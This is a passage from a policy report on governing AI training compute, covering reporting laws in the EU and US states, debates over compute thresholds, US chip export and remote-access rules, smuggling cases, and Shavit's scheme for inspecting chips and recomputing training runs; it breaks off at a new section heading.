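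Subtracting the developer's other declared projects from the unexplained total can make that total less accurate. Meta's model card lists another 8.5 million hours for the two smaller models, but Meta trained those models on machines with a different kind of network, so the hours belong to another cluster. The auditor needs to know where each job ran as well as how long it took.

The comparison becomes less informative as companies grow. At 40% utilisation, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 2% of that. If an auditor's estimate of the share used for inference was wrong by five percentage points, the error would be larger than the compute used in two such runs.

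The total is still worth having because it sets an upper limit on what a developer could secretly train with its chips. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company can supply the total. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) is too optimistic in arguing that the company can easily work out a customer's total FLOP because it bills by the hour. A bill shows how long the customer had the chips, not how heavily it used them, so it establishes only the maximum computation the customer could have done.

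To separate training from inference, an auditor would need job logs that record what each group of chips was doing, and some reason to trust them. Physical traces such as power use may help. Meta found that its chips could all start or stop drawing power together during training, which instantly changed the data centre's demand by tens of megawatts. A service that answers millions of unrelated questions should draw power more steadily, though a developer that wanted to hide a training run could presumably smooth out its power use.

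### What developers must report, and who sees it

Executive Order 14110 created the first national reporting duty. Companies training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training activities, the steps they took to protect the model from theft, who owned and held its parameters, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Companies also had to report the location and total capacity of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second.

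The cluster rule had the same problem with number formats, since reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit peak but only about 51,000 at their 8-bit peak. The rule would also have missed Meta's cluster of 24,576 chips, which could have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months at 40% utilisation. The separate duty to report the model would have covered such a run, but it relied on the company to report honestly.

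In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made these reports quarterly. It had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal duty to report large training runs.

The EU now requires developers to report more about compute than any of the American laws do. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large runs well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main training run begins. In the notification, the developer must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at that figure. Developers whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total, including after release.

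A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its compute count suggests, but it must supply the evidence and meet the extra duties while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are great enough. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

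Developers of smaller models have a lighter duty. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of these models must record the compute they used and show it to the authorities on request. The Act also allows the Commission to set measurement methods so that such documentation is "comparable and verifiable" (quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). This is close to the standard that Brundage and his co-authors found missing in 2020.

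California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law also requires developers to report serious incidents.

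New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and to create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

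| Law | Main compute threshold | What the developer reports | Who receives it | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster above 10²⁰ per second | Training activities, security, test results; cluster location and capacity | US Commerce Department | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Estimated compute and the method behind it | European Commission | The public sees a list of the models; the rest is confidential |
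| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, release reports, summaries of internal risks | The public; the Office of Emergency Services gets the summaries | Public-records requests do not reach the summaries |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework and incidents | The public and a state office | The state office will publish annual reports |

The two state laws use compute to determine which developers have duties, but do not require developers to report the figure. A company that calculates 9 × 10²⁵ operations for a new model can conclude that the laws do not cover it without showing anyone the calculation. In Europe, academics and journalists will be able to see which models are on the Commission's list, but not how much compute each one took.

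### Four duties and how they could grow

Belfield's paper, dated September 2024 and posted publicly in July 2025, sorts the requirements on frontier developers into four groups. Companies should notify the government before a frontier training run, tell it how they protect their models and buildings, report large data centres and large cloud jobs for foreign customers, and share safety test results. He proposes building on each group of requirements as models become more capable.

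The duty to notify could become a duty to submit a risk assessment and eventually to obtain a licence, as regulators already require for rocket launches. Security reports could lead to fixed standards. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to stop organised criminals and disloyal employees. Auditors of the largest data centres could receive detailed but anonymous usage reports and later inspect the machines. Regulators could also block the release of a model that failed independent tests. Belfield would persuade companies to cooperate by making cooperation a condition of access to the newest chips.

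He wrote when the American order was still in force and described his plan as a series of moderate steps. The order's revocation removed the basis for several of them. The EU still requires early notification, and both the EU and California still require developers to address security and testing. None of the three remaining laws in the table requires a developer to report its total computing capacity, which an auditor would need for the comparison that Brundage and his co-authors had in mind.

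Usage reports would fill part of that gap. In one version Belfield describes, the auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply would suggest that the chip was busy with something undeclared. He presents it as an advantage that the auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work. But as he describes it, a chip answering customers' questions would look the same as one training a secret model, so the auditor still could not tell the two apart.

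### The case against compute thresholds

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training compute grows. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, or tenfold about every nineteen months. Belfield expected thresholds to rise so that they would continue to cover only a few models, but the EU's has stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on an account of an internal note, reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold.

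Raising the threshold would reduce the burden on ordinary models, but it would also exempt more capable ones. Increasingly capable models already fall below a fixed FLOP threshold each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* notes that this trend could justify lowering the threshold, while better defences against misuse of AI could justify raising it.

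Critics of counting compute sometimes overstate their evidence. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the focus on FLOP misplaced and cites Pixelfly, a training method that maintains performance on an image-recognition test with fewer parameters and less compute. The paper puts the average reduction in FLOP at 200%, which is impossible, since a 100% reduction would leave no computation. Results on image recognition are also weak evidence about the largest language models. The paper makes a better point about disclosure, because most well-known commercial developers do not publish the FLOP counts that the approach depends on.

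"Effective compute" is a proposed correction that adjusts the raw count for the efficiency of the training method. If a new method needs half as much compute for the same result, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions it as a way to measure such improvements. However, somebody has to establish how much more efficient the new method is, which takes experiments and judgement, and the developer knows most about both. Regulators favour raw FLOP largely because it avoids disputes over such estimates.

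Distillation gets around the threshold more directly, because the EU's count leaves out the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirteenth of the threshold, however powerful its teacher was. The Commission's rules limit this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data privately. If a 405-billion-parameter model generated all 15.6 trillion tokens this way, it would add about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the small model over the threshold. Generating only a hundredth of the tokens would add very little.

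Inference is harder to include in the count, since much of it happens after release and other companies may carry it out. None of the three instruments that *Beyond Training* compares (the EU's Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging voluntary code) attaches a duty to the compute used to run a model. The paper also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get a frontier model while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference. The Commission's guidelines cover some of the first three, because they count inherited parameters and the same developer's later training, but they do not cover the fourth.

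Commercial models also provide evidence that more training compute does not always mean more ability. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months before it. OpenAI had apparently found that extra post-training on a smaller model helped more than another increase in pre-training. This was an outside estimate, and OpenAI's next model might have reversed the pattern. Even so, a regulator that ranked these two models' risk by FLOP would probably have put them in the wrong order.

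### The defence of thresholds as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They argue that regulators should use it to pick out models for a closer look, and then rely on evaluations and risk assessments to decide what precautions each one needs. Compute suits this first step because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can, at least in principle, check it. Tests of dangerous capabilities are a better guide to risk, but they require a model that already exists, and running all of them on every model would be expensive.

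The case of GPT-5 is less of a problem for a compute threshold used as a filter, which only has to catch both models, and both very likely exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold is more worrying. The EU can designate such a model, but only after the Commission learns that it exists and is unusually capable. California's and New York's laws give a developer whose model exceeds their thresholds no comparable chance to argue that it is harmless.

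A compute threshold used as a filter also has to exempt most models. If tens of models now exceed the EU's threshold, the Commission may spend its time on systems well behind the frontier. That is a good reason to update the threshold or to screen the models above it a second time. It is a weaker reason to stop counting compute, because the measures critics prefer mostly require the kind of examination that the filter is meant to reserve for a few models.

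The exact compute count matters much more when crossing a threshold leads to a ban. Under a reporting rule, a 30% error leads to an unnecessary or missed notification to the European Commission, but under a treaty it could lead one government to accuse another of cheating. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. Two would prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require licences or monitoring from 10²⁵. A third would prohibit training above 10²⁵, and the fourth above 10²⁴. Llama 3.1 405B would have been illegal under two of the four and subject to licensing or monitoring under the others.

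None of this covers inference, for which regulators would need records of how companies run their models. *Beyond Training* examines twenty possible mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and finds that major providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them commercially. Its author assigned the ratings himself, and a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The technology works best when the company running the model cooperates, and the paper rates none of the twenty as adequate against a capable state that wants to deceive. Monitoring inference also affects far more people than reporting on training runs does, because inference records may include what millions of users typed.

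## From 2022: what chip exporters and cloud providers must tell governments

The United States already collects some records about chips and their users, but its aim is to keep China from getting advanced computing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began its present controls on AI chips in October 2022, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. When a sale requires a licence, the exporter must tell BIS what the chips are and who is buying them before BIS decides whether to allow it.

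BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries in October 2023, to stop buyers from routing chips to China through them. It also required exporters to notify it before selling some less capable chips, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Through these notices, BIS learns of sales it may not want to stop. For most other destinations, exporters needed a licence if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS gives the example of a Chinese cloud company operating abroad. The words "for an entity" later became the subject of a legal dispute.

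### What a licence application contains

An exporter must apply through BIS's online system and state the total computing power of each item it wants to ship, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. Under one licensing policy, BIS also requires a list of remote users who are based in China, Russia or six other places, or have parent companies there. The recipient must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment to confirm the chips match the application.

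Exporters also have to ask questions on BIS's behalf. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS advised them to get a written statement that the data centre had the infrastructure to run the servers, and to look more closely at sites of 10 megawatts or more. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, 10 megawatts would run about 9,000 H100s. Chip factories have had similar duties since January 2025, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how they should vet and report newer customers.

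An application describes a plan, so it does not show whether the data centre kept to it or who rented the machines a year later.

### Know-your-customer rules for the cloud

In a 2023 paper, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme in which the US government would require cloud companies to identify customers who rent a lot of computing power, as banks identify account holders, and report the high-risk ones. They saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas chips are hard to recall once exported.

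*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud providers secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do, and act against those who break the rules. It argued that providers could do much of this without reading customers' data, using information they largely have already. They could use it to estimate how much compute a workload used and whether it was training or inference.

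A cloud provider keeps billing records and can measure power use and the volume of traffic between machines. It usually cannot see the training data, the code or the finished model's abilities, because contracts and encryption protect them. It sees least when it rents out whole machines and leaves the customer to run them. It also cannot easily tell whether the customer is working for somebody else.

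In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines. It would have required American cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers, collecting details such as addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. They would also have had to tell the department about transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. This rule, too, was still a draft when Executive Order 14110, the basis for its AI reporting duty, was revoked.

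Even a final rule would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips or an American developer using an American cloud.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the rule on remote access

The Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The rule required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and added a control on the parameters of some closed models, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Some approved data-centre operators would have had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one, under provisions that CustomsMobile reproduces. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced.

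Its replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides or will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company from a restricted country. The restricted countries are China, Macau and the other countries under American arms embargoes. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout because a recent executive order substitutes it for "artificial intelligence".

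The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre starts renting this much computing power to a Chinese company two years after buying the chips, it needs a licence, even if the original sale did not need one.

BIS also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, which BIS's summary does not mention.

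### The threshold in chips

The "significant volume" is more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's speed:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). With 8-bit numbers, its peak speed doubles but the bit length halves, so its TPP stays the same. TPP therefore avoids one of the ambiguities in the old American threshold for clusters.

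| Nvidia chip | Peak used, in trillions of operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 989 (16-bit) | 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | 4,500 (8-bit) | 36,000 | About 330 |
| GB300 | 15,000 (4-bit) | 60,000 | 200 |

The H100 figure is close to TechCrunch's estimate of 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports an earlier White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP equals roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which is also consistent with the H100 figure. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips, so three racks exceed the threshold.

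This is a low threshold. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for a single model. By OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, the chips would draw less than one megawatt, so inspectors would be unlikely to find them by looking for unusually large buildings or electricity bills, and BIS depends on companies to report them.

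BIS adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work as if they were one, so splitting the chips between buildings does not help a company stay under the threshold.

### Who tells whom

Some of the information under the November rule goes directly to BIS, but much of it goes first to the company selling the chips.

| Who discloses | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier that needs a licence | Chips, their TPP and the parties to the sale | BIS | Before shipment |
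| Foreign data centre | Its checks on customers, including who owns or controls them | The supplier, which must be able to produce the information | Before shipment |
| Supplier shipping without a licence | Notice that restricted use would need one later | The recipient | No date given in the firms' summaries |
| Data centre serving restricted companies above the threshold | Licence application | BIS | Before it starts, or within 90 days if it already does |
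| Supplier to American-owned recipients in the five countries | Parties and their parents, destination, end users, product, TPP, quantity and date | BIS | Monthly |
| Supplier using the exception for recommender systems | Customer, TPP provided and checks made | BIS | When it relies on the exception |

The 90 days end on 17 February 2027. A supplier cannot protect itself by not asking questions. If a data centre refuses to describe its customer checks, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" also includes awareness that something is highly probable.

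The hardest question is how to treat a customer who trains a model for someone else. A Singaporean start-up might, for example, rent 1,000 H100s in Japan and train a model for a company in Beijing. Holland & Knight read the rule as covering this case. The data centre's operator may be able to detect a large training job, but has no technical way to learn who ordered the model. The law firm Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), therefore advises data centres to obtain statements from customers about how they will use the chips, and contractual rights to audit those customers and end their service. These statements may deter honest companies from taking risky business, but a company willing to lie could still sign one.

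The exception for recommender systems has a similar weakness. It covers computing used only to rank or suggest products and content, for example on a shopping site. A data centre operator could notice an implausibly large job, but would otherwise have to trust the customer's claim that it never used the chips to train a chatbot.

### The evidence of rental and smuggling

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as American controls on China tightened, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but renting them abroad appeared to be legal.

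Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave more specific examples in an interview with Hindustan Times. He said the White House had stated that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 servers in Thailand. He also noted that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI developer is headquartered there. That figure is weaker evidence, because Singapore is a regional business centre and companies that buy chips there may run them elsewhere. Fedasiuk, who supports the rule, conceded that it is hard to say exactly how much computing power Chinese developers rent in the region. Licence applications could give BIS its first systematic data on these rentals, at least those that companies declare.

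Smuggling is harder to measure. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* (2026), Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its founding in 2023 or soon after and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which it denies. The US government put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026. If the account of its approval is right, it weakens the case for leaving customer checks to companies that profit from the sale.

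BIS issued the rule days after Jensen Huang briefly resigned from Nvidia amid a scandal connected to Megaspeed. Fedasiuk thinks the affair made the government much more willing to act.

Another case emerged after BIS had published the rule. Bloomberg found a GB300 rack listed as collateral in a Shanghai company's filings for a 96 million yuan loan, as Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* also reports. Reporters used the rack's serial number and a public warranty database to trace it to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Gigabyte said it had sent the rack to Malaysia as a licensed sample in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How the rack reached Shanghai remains unclear, and Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had moved it. If Gigabyte is right, the licence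 recorded where the rack was supposed to be, but reporters had to find its actual location through loan filings.

### Tracking the chips themselves

The Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by a large margin in 2026, and senators put a version into their annual defence bill (Mondaq, 2026).

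One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal from a server in a known place and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within one thousandth of a second proves the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. Network delays make the chip seem farther away than it is. The chip also has to sign its reply, or a smuggler could have another machine near the server answer for it.

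Nvidia plans to require location checks from specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, but has given no start date. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai, but not always enough to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres across the strait.

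A location check might have caught the Shanghai rack. It would have found nothing wrong with the servers in Thailand, because they were where their owner said they were, and a Chinese company was using them from abroad. Regulators need both location data to detect smuggling and customer records to detect rental.

### Whether BIS may license computing

BIS used to tell cloud companies that its export regulations did not cover computing power provided as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Fedasiuk says Commerce Department lawyers had concluded in the mid-2000s that the department had no authority over such services. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would grant that authority, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale sees this history as a reason to doubt that existing law supports the whole rule. A company challenging the rule could ask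 why BIS supported a bill to grant a power it now claims it already had.

BIS's answer relies on the fact that American export law still applies to a chip after it leaves the country. BIS says that changing the chip's use from a permitted to a prohibited one counts as a "transfer (in-country)", for which it can require a licence. On this view, BIS is regulating how the chip is used, and the cloud service is only the means of using it. The argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips for a Chinese customer's use. It looks weaker when a data centre only gives a new customer remote access to chips it has owned for years.

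BIS also says that part of the restriction dates from 2023. In its view, chips have since then been "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company bought them or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Their reports could provide a good deal of information about past rentals, but National Law Review treats BIS's claim as a retroactive ban because the 2023 text did not expressly mention remote computing. In guidance issued in May, BIS (2026) had also told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using their chips if they otherwise complied with the regulations.

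In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of a split within the government.

### Confidentiality, state power and allies

A data centre operator has to check every customer to find out which ones are under Chinese control, so a German hospital renting chips for medical research may have to explain who owns it and what it plans to do with them. The answers can reach the operator's chip supplier, which may also sell to the operator's rivals. Customer lists and purchase plans are valuable to competitors even when they contain nothing about the customers' work.

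Heim and his co-authors respond that identities and quantities reveal much less than the content of a job, and that a regulator can limit its requests to very large customers. This limit protects fewer customers as thresholds fall. Many ordinary businesses could reach the November threshold of 200 GB300s, although it counts only computing power for restricted companies.

Governments could also use these records for purposes unrelated to exports. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes customer checks, a chip registry and location verification in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button", with which governments could halt large training runs worldwide. People who fear uncontrolled AI may welcome this, but the same records would help a government find and cut off a company it disliked. The November rule already lets BIS impose licence requirements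 on individual companies by letter. China has suspicions too, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers had called for tracking.

The rule puts a heavier burden on foreign companies than on American ones. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can receive chips without the new country licence as long as the supplier files monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Both need a licence to serve large Chinese customers. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Data centres in Europe can keep buying American chips for ordinary customers, but Katten expects even the data centres' lenders to start checking who those customers are.

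Fedasiuk thinks the cost should be small, since companies ought to know whom they are dealing with, but Holland & Knight expect a significant burden. Both could be right, because asking a customer's name is much easier than tracing its ultimate parent through several countries. Host countries may want their own records too. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

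The largest gap for anyone overseeing American developers is inside the United States. BIS will receive a report when an American company's data centre in Malaysia gets 500 GB300s, but the export rules require none if the same company installs 500,000 in Texas and trains its next model on them. The federal duty to report large training runs ended in January 2025. An auditor counting a developer's machines could use BIS's monthly reports for part of the overseas total, if BIS agreed to share them. The auditor would have to get the rest from the developer and its landlords, and even a full count would not show whether the model was safe.

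## From 2023: technical proof of how AI chips were used

Export records show where chips went and sometimes who rents them, but not what the chips computed. A training run that breaks a rule can use the same machines as one that complies and differ only in its code and data. An inspector could tell them apart by reading everything, but the developer would have to hand over its model, data and methods. Since 2023, researchers have looked for evidence that would show whether a developer followed a rule while revealing as little else as possible.

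Miles Brundage and his co-authors called for security features in AI chips in 2020. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how such features could support inspections. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) The inspector might be a regulator checking a company or a government checking a rival. The rule being enforced might cap training compute, or forbid certain data or models that score too well on a test of dangerous skills. Shavit assumes the developer wants to break the rule but will do so only if it can still appear to comply.

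### Shavit's scheme, step by step

In this scheme, firmware (the basic software that controls the chip) pauses the chip's work at random moments and copies the model parameters stored on it. Large models do not fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only a slice of the model. The developer stores the snapshot, and the chip computes a hash of it, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the snapshot can compute the hash again, but nobody can reconstruct the snapshot from the hash or, in practice, find different data with the same hash. The chip keeps the hash where the developer cannot change it, or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.

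Inspectors then choose chips at random from a register of all the chips the developer owns. They visit the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number to confirm that the developer has not secretly resold it. They also read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit expects that a developer with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its protections, but would usually leave damage that an inspector can see.

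The developer must account for every hash the inspectors find by providing a training transcript, which contains the settings of the run, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints (full copies of the parameters saved during training). At first the inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript. These commit the developer to one account of the run before it knows how the inspectors will test that account.

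Finally, the developer loads the real transcript onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares its result with the checkpoint the developer saved. If the two are close for every stretch of training the inspectors choose, the transcript is probably genuine. The cluster can then add up the compute or test the finished model, and report only whether the run complied.

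### How many chips an inspector must check

Suppose that a share f of the developer's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run, and that the inspector checks n chips at random. The chance of finding at least one of them is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f of the chips hold evidence, each check misses with probability 1 − f, and the inspector fails only if all n checks miss. If 1% of the chips hold evidence and the inspector checks 300, the chance that every check misses is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of detection is about 95%. The inspector would need 230 checks for a 90% chance of detection and 459 for 99%.

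This result depends on several assumptions. The register must list every chip, and the developer must be unable to predict or influence which ones the inspector picks. The formula treats each pick as independent, which is approximately true when the sample is a small part of the fleet. Most importantly, it assumes the inspector always recognises the evidence on a chip that holds it. If the inspector recognised it only half the time, the effective share would fall to 0.5% and the chance of detection to 78%.

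Fleet size affects the formula only through f. A run on 1,000 chips uses 1% of a fleet of 100,000 and 0.1% of a fleet of a million. In the larger fleet, 300 checks would find the run only 26% of the time, and reaching 95% confidence would take about 3,000 checks.

In Shavit's own calculation, a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP that lasts a year needs 314 H100s working at full speed, or 0.31% of a fleet of 100,000. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those 314 chips will have taken at least one in any 30-day period, so f, the share of the fleet holding a snapshot from the run, is 0.30%. The inspector then needs 771 checks over the year for a 90% chance of detecting the run.

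| Size of the run (FLOP) | Checks a year in a fleet of 100,000 chips | Checks a year in a fleet of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | Too large for this fleet | 58 |

Assuming that the chips run at full speed is cautious, because at 40% utilisation the run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need two and a half times as many chips, and about 310 checks would be enough. Another assumption favours the developer, because Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the legal threshold. Snapshots from before a run crosses the threshold look the same as those of a legal run.

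Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to find a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. He calculated that 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that is 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. His hypothetical fleet has about twice the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimates the world had at the end of 2025, so the staffing estimate is still reasonable. But it covers only the checks on chips, not the recomputation that follows them.

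### Whether recomputation can catch a false record

Repeating a training run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors would again have to check a sample. If a developer divided its transcript into 10,000 stretches and falsified 1% of them, repeating 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one falsified stretch, using 3% of the original compute. Isambard-AI would need nearly seven months to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B, but could repeat 3% of it in about six days. A public body could therefore run such checks, although the developer would have to trust that its data would be safe on the machine.

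A false stretch is less certain to fail the test. Chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so even an honest rerun drifts from the original. Inspectors therefore have to allow some difference, and a carefully made fake might fall within it. Shavit adapted proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for showing who had trained a model, which other researchers had already found ways to fool. A developer hiding a violation is a harder opponent than a thief claiming someone else's model, because the developer knows the true history of the run and may be willing to use more compute on a fake than on the run itself. Shavit left an efficient and provably secure test as an open problem.

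Recent work has made recomputation more practical, mostly for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model and want to check that it did the work. *OVIG* (2026) finds exact replay difficult to deploy in systems tuned for speed, so it compares gradients (the adjustments that training makes to a model) and allows for normal numerical variation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also accepts results within a tolerance and lets customers check separate blocks of the work in parallel. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses sealed records of the training to choose which parts to repeat, but it studies audits in which the checker can see the model's state, access that a customer may be given but a foreign inspector almost certainly would not.

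Inference is easier to repeat than training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model can already produce bit-for-bit identical output when the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. It also reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes one of its leading models repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, combining recomputation with network taps, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

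### Enclaves that sign for their own work

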